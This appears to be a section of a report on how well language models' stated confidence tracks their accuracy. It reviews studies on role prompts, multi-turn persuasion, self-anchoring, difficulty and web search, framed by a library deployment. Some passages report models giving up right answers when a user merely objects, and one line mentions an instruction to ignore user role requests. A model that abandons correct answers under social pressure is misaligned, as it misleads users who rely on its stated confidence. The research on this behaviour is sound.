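Deployers often begin their instructions with a role, such as "You are an expert reference librarian". Xu and colleagues told their models to play an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models then answered the questions and estimated their scores by the answer-free method.

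They compared each role with the model's judgment of itself:

overplacement = (role's confidence − role's accuracy) − (own confidence − own accuracy)

Suppose a model expects to get six of ten questions right and gets six. In the role of an expert, it expects nine and still gets six. Its overplacement is the difference between the two overestimates, 3 − 0 = 3 questions. All three models had positive overplacement as experts and negative overplacement as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4o and Llama also rated the randomly chosen person too low, but Claude's estimates for this role were fairly balanced.

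Xu and colleagues also assigned roles by gender, race and age. Again, the answers hardly changed, so the differences came mainly from confidence. Llama and Claude underestimated themselves in all of these roles. They did so more as women than as men, and more as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. GPT-4o varied much less. The paper is inconsistent on race. Its introduction describes the models as more confident in an Asian role than in others, but its conclusion lists that role among those that made most models underconfident.

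A role that raises a model's confidence without improving its answers works like an officer's praise after a witness makes an identification. If an expert role led the model in the earlier 200-question example to state 90% confidence every time, 65% of its 90% answers would be right, down from 70%.

The role in the library's instructions is a system variable for the library, because the library sets it. But a visitor can also assign a role by writing "answer as a professor of engineering would", and the library controls that only as far as the model obeys an instruction to ignore such requests.

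### Why the results differ

Ghosh and colleagues found almost no agreement between formats, Xia and colleagues found a modest spread, and Kale found high correlations. One likely reason is that the studies changed the question by different amounts. Kale's two requests used the same scale and nearly the same words, while Ghosh and colleagues compared a number with a label and a bet. Within Xia and colleagues' study, the models were more consistent across scales and nouns than between numbers and phrases, which fits this explanation.

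Model size could also explain the difference. Xia and colleagues found that larger models were steadier, and their smallest model has 7 billion parameters, the same as Ghosh and colleagues' largest. In the test of hedges, though, the smaller GPT-5-Nano ordered its hedges more consistently across question sets (0.90) than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.32), at least when unhedged sentences were counted.

The studies also measured stability differently, which matters a lot when a model gives high numbers to everything. Suppose a model states 95, 95, 96, 95 and 94% for five answers under one wording, and 95, 96, 94, 95 and 95% under another. No figure moved by more than two points, so the model would get an almost perfect score for robustness, but the correlation between the two sets is −0.5. Most of the numbers Ghosh and colleagues collected were between 90 and 100, so their order depended on small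 differences like these. A yes-or-no bet also has only two possible values, so it cannot rank answers as finely as a detailed scale, and even a consistent model would score below 1 on that comparison.

The low correlations are still a problem. If a model's stated confidence barely changes, it is of little use for ranking the model's answers. The 26.8% of cases in which the model claimed at least 90% confidence and then declined the bet are also contradictory, however correlation is measured. None of the three studies offered the bet to a large model. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain, which suggests that some models' stated confidence matches their decisions better than this.

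## How later turns and memory change a model's confidence

In the library example, the model answers one question and states its confidence once. Real visitors object, ask for details and come back the next day, and the model may state a different confidence each time.

A witness has some memory of how sure she felt when she chose, but a language model usually has only text to go by. When the visitor sends a second message, the library's software gives the model its instructions, the first question, the answer "Sugeno, 90%" and the new message, and the model computes its next answer from all of these. The library can edit that input before sending it, for example by removing the earlier answer. Researchers can do the same to test how a model's confidence changes when it sees its own earlier answer.

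### The model's own earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, ran such a test mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and then invited it to reconsider. The model could see its first answer in half of the tests, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". They calculated the model's confidence from the rescaled probabilities of the two answer letters, so the results concern an internal signal rather than a percentage the model stated.

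When the second message contained no new information, the model never changed an answer it could see. When it could not see its answer, it switched to the other latitude in at most about one case in eight, judging by the averages in the paper. Some of these switches are due to chance, because the model picks its tokens with some randomness.

Sticking to an answer was harmful because the model's confidence changed too, even though a reminder that it chose b contains no information about where Ban Pa Sak lies. On average, the model's confidence was within 0.1 points of what it should have been when the answer was hidden, but 21 points too high when the answer was in view.

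Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested whether the model had copied its first answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model dropped the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, so it took the question into account.

In the latitude test, the model had written the visible answer itself. It does not have to, according to Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and paired each question with each of its four options. They placed the option either in the model's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, so that only the apparent author differed. They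 then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

The study tested six open models, a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Confidence was higher when the option appeared in the model's turn, by an average of 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a choice among seven labels from "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the increase was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

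Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it. This lowered the ECE by an average of 9.8 to 26.1 points, depending on how they asked for the confidence. But three of the four options in this test are always wrong, so almost anything that makes a model less confident will lower its ECE. In the library, where most answers may be right, the same change could make the model underconfident.

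### Advice from someone who disagrees

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues also gave the model advice, which they told it came from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice was either the same latitude the model had picked or the other one. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy freely.

Probability theory determines how much such advice should matter. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, the adviser's accuracy is a, and the adviser picks the other option, then

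new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If the model is 80% confident in its answer and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The model should still keep its answer.

When its first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the formula allows. In the example, a shift of that size would take its confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, its confidence rose by only about 1.1 times the amount the formula allows.

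With two options, the formula implies that a model should switch answers only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched much more readily. With an adviser who was right 60% of the time, it changed its answer in more than half of cases when its initial confidence was below about 92%. With a 70% adviser, the threshold was 96%. Even with a 50% adviser, who is no better than chance, it usually switched when its confidence was below 77%.

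In an ordinary conversation the model can see its earlier answer, which boosts its confidence in that answer and partly cancels its overreaction to opposing advice. After opposing advice, the model switched answers 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Compared with the formula, its confidence in that answer was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. The error was smaller in the visible case only because the two effects offset each other. When Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had.

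OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also held on to visible answers. GPT-4o gave too much weight to opposing advice as well, but the researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its token probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek did not follow the advice at all. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues have since published a version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

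### Persuasion

Unlike an adviser with a stated accuracy, a library visitor is likely to say that he is sure the model is wrong and give some reason. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested something closer to the visitor's case. They asked a model a question, replied to its answer with a message urging it to change its mind, and measured the calibration of its second answer. They drew the message at random from a collection of persuasive techniques.

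For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the sequence likelihood rose by 19.98 points on trivia questions, 14.24 on science questions and 10.30 on search queries (the paper's results table implies 10.85). The sequence likelihood is the confidence computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The model became overconfident, and its ECE on trivia after the message was 26. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, answers with an average confidence of 80% would be right 54% of the time.

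The table shows the ECE for several signals before and after one persuasive message. The last row shows a correction that Zhang, Li and colleagues developed.

| Signal, Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | NQ (search queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 → 26.4 | 7.3 → 21.6 | 24.1 → 35.0 |
| Agreement among samples | 19.8 → 28.1 | 33.0 → 30.1 | 20.9 → 21.8 |
| P(True) | 22.9 → 32.5 | 18.2 → 22.4 | 32.8 → 43.5 |
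| Stated confidence | 22.0 → 41.7 | 15.1 → 32.1 | 41.7 → 51.1 |
| MTCal | 5.0 → 2.3 | 5.4 → 6.4 | 5.2 → 6.1 |

Stated confidence, the only one of these signals a visitor sees, got worse on all three sets. Agreement among samples held up better, though it was already poor on the science questions.

Answers changed from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where the model's confidence rose after the message, its answer had changed from right to wrong. A user who took the rise in confidence as a sign that the discussion had settled the matter would have been misled in those conversations.

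Averaged over the methods compared, the ECE rose by 10.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.6 for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 2.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The messages pushed the model to change its answer whether or not that answer was right. Real visitors who object will sometimes be right, so accuracy would probably fall less in a real library.

MTCal, the correction, is a small two-layer network that takes the language model's hidden states as input and outputs a confidence. To train it, Zhang, Li and colleagues grouped the answers at each turn of the conversation by sequence likelihood and had the network predict the share of right answers in each group. If answers with a likelihood of about 0.85 are right 80% of the time at the first turn but only 50% of the time after an objection, the network learns to output about 80% at the first turn and 50% after the objection. Training MTCal does not change the language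 model.

Separating the turns was important. When the researchers trained the same network on all turns pooled together, its ECE on the trivia questions after one message was 21.3, compared with 2.3 for MTCal. A network trained only on trivia worked nearly as well on the other two sets of questions.

MTCal improved other scores less. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on trivia, it fell from 22.2 with sequence likelihood to 20.0 with MTCal, measured over whole conversations. Stating 50% every time would score 25. For Gemma 2 on science questions, plain stated confidence scored better (10.7) than MTCal (12.2). MTCal therefore seems much better at correcting the general level of confidence than at identifying wrong answers.

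MTCal also needs the model's hidden states, which a library can read if it runs an open model on its own computers but not if it uses a closed model such as those behind ChatGPT. Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried scoring the model's latest answer against the original question alone, leaving out the conversation in between. This needs token probabilities but no hidden states. With this method, the calibration of Llama's sequence likelihood hardly deteriorated, with an ECE of 7.6 at the first turn, 8.1 at the second and 9.4 at the fifth. A likely reason is that the model gives an answer it adopted under pressure a much lower probability once the pressure is removed.

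One method used MTCal's confidence to steer the model's choice of words, combining the best candidates from the first turn with those from the current one. Llama's accuracy then stayed fairly stable through several rounds of persuasion. Telling the model how confident it had been worked less well, and warning it that users might mislead it worked worst.

Newer models still react differently to pressure. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave 200 reasoning and mathematics questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. They replied to the answers with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" and also asked for a numerical confidence. Neither reply contains an argument, so a model should change its answer only if it finds a mistake when it checks its work. Some models gave up right answers anyway, while others resisted and stated confidence that better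 matched their accuracy. Accuracy before the challenge did not explain the difference, so a deployer who chooses a model for accuracy alone may get one that easily gives up right answers under pressure.

### Being told right or wrong

An objection may be mistaken, but truthful feedback about which answers were wrong could help a model adjust its confidence in the next ones, as people sometimes do with practice. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports a test of this on six open models, four versions of Gemma 3 and two Llama models.

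Each model first worked through pairs of words, copying the second word in some pairs and making one up in others. It then judged whether each word in a series had been given to it or was one it had made up, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the conditions, each new item began with a message about whether the previous response had been correct.

Feedback changed the models' confidence without making it more informative. On a six-point scale, the average rating was 0.06 points higher for right judgments than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Both differences are tiny, so confidence was almost useless for judging accuracy in either case.

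Llama 3.3 70B showed the clearest split between accuracy and confidence. In the shorter version of the test, feedback made it better at telling its own words from words from outside, raising its d' from 2.01 to 2.28. But the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34, which is worse than chance, so right judgments tended to have lower ratings than wrong ones. This came from a difference between the two kinds of word. Among words from outside, Llama's confidence tracked its accuracy better with feedback, but pooling both kinds reversed the relationship, which can happen if a model gives higher ratings to the kind of word it more often gets wrong.

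By contrast, Gemma 3 12B's d' fell to −0.95 with feedback, meaning it tended to call its own words external and external words its own. Feedback also made the models more likely to miscopy words.

Wells and Bradfield gave witnesses false feedback about the same choice whose confidence they measured. The word-pair experiment gave models true feedback about earlier items, which is more like practice than praise. But that feedback only told the models whether a response was right, not why it was wrong. The word-pair paper suggests that this may be why the feedback failed to sharpen the models' confidence, and contrasts the models with weather forecasters, who check their forecasts against the weather every day and are very well calibrated. Judging where a word came from is also very different from answering a reference question, and none of the six models was a leading commercial one.

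### Turns that add nothing

A conversation can also get longer without any feedback or objection. If each turn adds useful information, a model should become more confident as it becomes more accurate. But it might become more confident just because the conversation is longer.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this with their city-guessing game, in which clues arrive one at a time, and a similar game about objects. At a given turn, they measured how much the model's confidence changed after a useful clue, and how much it changed if they replaced the clue with an empty exchange, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". The empty exchange should not change the model's confidence.

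They also tried a signal of their own, P(Sufficient), which is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the clues so far are enough to show that its answer is the only possible one. The table shows the average change for the city game in percentage points, first after an empty exchange and then after a useful clue.

| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | P(Sufficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
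| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.7, −0.2 | +11.8, +9.7 | +1.7, +9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +2.4, +12.5 | 0.0, +7.0 | −11.3, +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.1, −9.3 | −3.8, +10.3 | −21.3, +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −3.3, +6.4 | +14.6, +29.3 | −11.8, −13.0 |

Empty exchanges distorted P(True) more than the other measures in this game. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose more after an empty exchange than after a useful clue. Stated confidence moved little after empty exchanges, but in the two smaller models it did not rise after useful clues either. P(Sufficient) usually rose after a useful clue and fell after an empty exchange, which is the desired pattern because an empty exchange rules out no cities. In Qwen2.5 72B, however, both kinds of turn lowered it.

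Across both games, five signals and four models, a useful clue changed confidence significantly in 27 of 40 comparisons, and an empty exchange did so in 18. Empty exchanges often lowered confidence, so longer conversations do not always make models surer. In the object game, for example, P(True) fell by an average of 3.9 points after an empty exchange.

The level of stated confidence was a bigger problem than these changes. Llama 3.1 8B stated about 88% confidence before the next clue in the city game, but its guesses over the whole game were right only about 15% of the time. Many cities still fitted the clues, so such high confidence in one of them was not justified.

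Few studies have tested how neutral conversation affects the confidence of 2026 models, and those studies are small. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 four neutral follow-ups, such as a request to elaborate. On factual and technical questions, confidence stayed close to 100%. On open-ended questions, Claude's confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. Across all questions, Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 points, while that of the other two models changed by less than one. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three models. Each of these averages comes from 15 questions.

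Harshavardhan also reports large changes in ECE that are hard to accept. When he put the same questions to Gemini five times in separate conversations, its ECE fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. Gemini had no trace of its earlier attempts and so could not improve with practice, which means the drop must come from chance or from how he scored the answers. Neither this study nor Saadat and Nemzer's includes later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

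### Summaries and stored notes

A deployer can replace the earlier turns of a conversation with a summary, which is shorter and therefore cheaper. Zhang, Yang and colleagues gave the model the same clues either as a conversation or as a short summary in a single message. Accuracy hardly differed, with gaps of one to two points in either direction in the examples they give. A 2025 study by Laban and colleagues found that models do worse when information arrives over several turns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that this did not happen in their games because the games need no complicated arithmetic.

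Confidence changed much more than accuracy did. In the city game, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87% with the conversation to 73% with the summary, and its P(True) fell from 81% to 52%. The stated confidence of the 70-billion-parameter version rose from 81% to 88%. P(Sufficient) nearly always fell, in one case from 63% to 13%. A library that starts summarising long conversations would therefore have to remeasure how often its model is right when it gives 90% confidence, even if the answers are as good as before.

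Some products also keep notes from one conversation to the next. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, reports that the software that condenses conversations into these notes can drop the hedges, so that a tentative remark later comes back as a plain fact.

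## Model limitations a deployer cannot remove, and whether confidence reflects them

A library can reword its confidence question, hide the model's earlier answer or shorten a long conversation, but it cannot give the model a fact missing from its training or make a logic puzzle easier. Like distance and darkness in a robbery, such limits reduce accuracy, and the library can only estimate by how much. Witnesses who had seen the culprit from moderately far away seldom claimed to be sure, which kept their confident identifications trustworthy. A visitor can rely on a 90% confidence rating on a hard question only if the model likewise seldom reports high confidence on such questions.

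### Missing facts, hard questions and training

The simplest limit is a fact missing from the model's training data. In August 2026, Kale asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training, such as who currently runs a company. The models could search the web, but each answered between 6% and 12.5% of the questions without searching, and none of those answers was right.

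Language models also have trouble with rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical argument for this, with birthdays as the example. Nothing else about a person predicts her birthday, so a model that has seen the date only once has little basis for telling it from other plausible dates. By this argument, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned only to predict such text should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

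A model can also fail on questions that require no rare knowledge. For example, it can misapply the rules of a puzzle about the order in which students can give their reports, even when the puzzle states every rule.

Developers could train a model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests used to compare models discourage this. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. In the bet that Ghosh and colleagues offered their models, a mistake lost two points, so the same guess would lose 1.7 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. A library can tell its model that it may abstain, but it can't change what the developer rewarded.

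Training may also raise stated confidence directly. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that if people prefer answers that sound sure, this training will teach the model to express more confidence, but they did not test this.

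### If confidence stayed the same

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, but gets 90 out of 100 easy questions right and only 40 out of 100 hard ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on the easy questions. On the hard ones, the PPV of a 90% answer is 40%, so visitors are six times as likely to get a wrong answer at the same stated confidence. If a fifth of the library's questions are hard, 80% of its answers are right overall, and the library may not notice that the shortfall from 90% comes from the hard questions.

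Now suppose the model states 90% for only 20 of the 100 hard questions and gets 18 of those right. It states about 28% for the other 80 and gets 22 right. Its accuracy is still 40%. It gives fewer 90% answers than it did on the easy questions, but they are just as trustworthy.

Keeping 90% confidence accurate on harder questions requires more of a model than the distance experiment required of witnesses. The PPVs in that experiment assumed that half of the lineups contained the culprit at either distance, whereas harder questions lower a model's base rate of correct answers. When the model is right 90% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1, so it can accurately state 90% every time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When it is right 40% of the time, the odds are 2 to 3, and reaching 9 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 13.5. Keeping the likelihood ratio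 constant as questions get harder, as witnesses seem roughly to do when their view is poor, would not be enough.

### Eleven models on easy and hard tests

Michael and colleagues measured how much confidence changes with difficulty. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on five existing question sets and one they built, and asked for a probability with each answer. Across all the sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

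The table shows six of the models on two of the sets. One contains reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The other contains logic puzzles from the LSAT, the entrance exam for law schools.

| Model | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 88% | 68% | 29% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 79% | 36% | 86% |
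| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 86% | 38% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 83% | 45% | 71% |
| o3 | 98% | 76% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 93% | 97% | 98% |

Claude Haiku 3 comes close to the invented model that never changes its confidence. Its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points from the reading questions to the puzzles, while its confidence stayed at about 67%. GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles than on the reading questions. The two models in the last rows solved nearly all the puzzles, so the puzzles were not hard for them.

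A visitor who gets a confident answer needs to know how often confident answers are right, but these averages cover all answers. In some cases the averages still limit how many of the confident answers can be right. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 90% confidence on the puzzles and got 38% of them right. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, at least 65% of its answers must have had a confidence of 70% or higher. Even if all of its right answers were in that group, at most 59% of the group was right.

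The logic results cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model answered in a usable format. They also left out 54 responses across the study that contained phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Including them might have made the models look somewhat better calibrated.

Reading questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a set of questions in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks the model to guess the age at death and to state how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. The models' stated confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the actual probability did. On average, they stated 34.2% for the 1-year margin, when the actual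 probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92.0%.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. It can arise even when people are not trying to appear competent. If confidence is only a noisy indication of the chance of being right, it will vary less than that chance does, which produces this pattern.

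Some models adjusted their confidence much more than others. When the best possible guess became 10 points less likely to be right, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by about 10 points, which means its confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's overconfidence grew by about 6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 1. The average increase was 1.7 points for models that reason at length before answering and 7.3 for the others.

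Part of that advantage may come from remembering the life tables. Another model judged that between 50% and 72% of the answers from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 clearly drew on them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 also reason before answering, but the judge found clear use of the tables in only three of their answers, and weaker signs in about a third of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 8% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Even so, overconfidence grew by 1.8 points for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 3.3 for Claude Sonnet 4, much less than for most models that do not reason.

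### Difficulty that a model does not notice

A misleading detail can make a question harder without the model detecting the change, much as a witness may not know that the robber has changed his appearance.

In Akimitsu (2026), *Wrong and More Confident*, 38 models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but was not. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. In separate requests, the models rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on average. The difference could be due to chance (p = .071), but there is no sign that the models rated the harder versions as harder.

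Even without the extra passage, the ratings predicted success only weakly. The models solved about 67% of the problems in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% in the next quarter and 38% in the quarter they rated hardest, so they could pick out the hardest problems but hardly distinguished among the rest. These ratings also differ from confidence reported with an answer, because the models gave them before solving the problems and might have lowered their confidence after getting stuck.

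### The MMLU-Pro audit

The largest gaps between confidence and accuracy come from small models on questions far beyond their ability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question. The models picked a letter without reasoning first, which probably lowered their accuracy, and then stated their confidence in a separate message.

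One wording was an instruction to state confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and the other was a question about how confident the model was, to be answered as a percentage. The table shows, in percentage points, how far average stated confidence exceeded accuracy under each wording.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, decimal | Gap, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 78 | 77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 60 | 32 |
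| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 67 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 71 | 70 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 61 | 70 |

Every model remained overconfident under both wordings, and the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points for four of the five. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose second figure is less reliable because it gave enough readable percentages under only one version of the exam prompt. Formats and roles can change a model's stated confidence a lot, but rewording the request would not have corrected these models' overconfidence. Gemma scored not far above the 10% expected from random guessing on this exam, while its stated confidence was above 90%.

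The models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than the token probability they had given to the letter they chose. On four easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated. The audit therefore supports the conclusion that small models can keep stating high confidence when both their accuracy and their token probabilities have dropped, but not that they are overconfident in general.

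Some answers came with no usable confidence number. On a film-review sentiment test, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its answers with one version of the prompt, but in at least 94% with three other versions. If a library averaged only the readable numbers, its calibration results would not show this failure.

### Where the stated number comes from

On MMLU-Pro, the model's stated confidence did not fall along with its token probabilities, which suggests that the stated number does not just repeat those probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated what it reflects, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Six measures of the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the model's hidden state at the line break just after the answer explained 38%.

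Other experiments suggest that the model uses this hidden state when it states its confidence. In one, the researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from a question on which the model was unsure into its processing of a question on which it was confident. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping hidden states between two questions with similar confidence did not shift the stated confidence in a consistent direction. In another experiment, the researchers prevented the model from looking back at the question and answer when it was about to state its confidence. This made hardly any difference, which suggests that the model had evaluated its answer before it reached the request to state its confidence.

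In this test, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well overall than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75, although a separate evaluation of the answer could in principle catch mistakes that token probabilities miss. The same mechanism also appeared in two smaller models, including one that reasons before it answers, but no leading commercial model was tested.

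Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and asked for the confidence again. In some cases it dropped sharply, so the model had given its wrong answer higher confidence than the right one. By comparing the two versions, they identified a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers.

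Adjusting ten of these components while the model was stating its confidence reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.020 for the Llama model. A weaker adjustment to Llama gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The stronger adjustment brought average confidence closer to accuracy but seems to have made the model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

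Only a library that runs an open model itself could make such an adjustment. For any other library, the link between the model's evaluation of an answer and the confidence number on the screen is an estimator variable.

### Evidence that confidence does reflect difficulty

Other results are more favourable to stated confidence. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. High-confidence answers were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell.

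The base rate partly explains this. The models got 81% of the questions right on average, and the best got about 95%, so a confident answer needed little more evidence to reach 90%. The result pools all 20 models, and a confident answer from the weakest, which got 60% right, may have deserved less trust. Godoy also notes that the exams are public, so the models may have seen the questions and answers in training. A library's visitors will ask some questions that no exam has included.

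Some models are underconfident. In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3 stated 76% confidence on the reading questions but got 98% right, and it was also underconfident on the logic puzzles. The models also judged a set of answers, about half of which the researchers had made false. o3's average confidence in these answers was within two points of the share that were right, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 96%. Each model was told that the answers were its own, which may have raised its confidence, as in the experiments on who appears to have written an answer. A library that discounted every model's stated confidence by the same amount would make o3's less accurate.

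An internal signal can follow difficulty closely in simple tasks. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent to an experiment on viewing conditions. They showed models images and asked questions with two possible answers, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They varied the size of the difference and produced many versions of each image that differed only in irrelevant details. They measured confidence as the gap between the scores a model gave the two answers before converting them into probabilities.

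On the contrast task, this gap was a better predictor of whether Qwen2.5 7B was right (AUROC 0.907) than the actual difficulty of the image (0.864). Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger gap were more often right. When the model made a mistake on an easy image, the gap tended to be small, just as a witness who picks the wrong face after a good view should have low confidence. Models that were allowed to abstain withheld their low-confidence answers, and nearly all the answers they gave were right.

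In more complex visual reasoning, the gap still helped predict whether an answer was right, but the full pattern disappeared. These results also concern an internal signal, not the number that visitors see.

Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may reveal more about whether its answer is right. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, do 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, the effort the task took, their ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. For most of the models, another rating predicted mistakes better than confidence did. On hard tasks, the best rating had an AUROC 6.7 points higher than confidence for the commercial models and 8.9 points higher for the open ones.

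Those gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Effort was the best rating most often and was also less optimistic than confidence. It worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked better on tasks that require recalling facts. A library whose visitors mostly ask about facts would therefore gain less from asking about effort.

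### Switching on web search

Kale used 783 questions about events before May 2024 to measure how a search tool affects models' accuracy and confidence. The models could in principle answer these questions from memory. Each model answered them once without web search and once with the option of searching up to twice.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
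|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Without search, all four models were fairly well calibrated, even the two that got only about half the questions right. They were far better calibrated than the small models were on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that newer commercial models can lower their stated confidence when they lack a fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most recent model with a calibration error reported in these studies, none of which tested GPT-6 Astra.

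With search, accuracy rose and calibration got worse for every model. Kale describes the models as overconfident once they could search, but the figures do not fully fit that description. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time with search, so even if it had stated 100% for every answer, its confidence would have been only 9 points too high on average, but the reported ECE is 17 points. The same is true of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose reported ECEs are also larger than overconfidence alone could produce. Either the models were also underconfident in many right answers, or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers from the accuracy figures. Kale's counts of changed answers for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also incompatible with the reported accuracies, so the size of the calibration loss is uncertain.

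The counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 do add up. It searched on 681 of the 783 questions, which changed 295 answers from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong.

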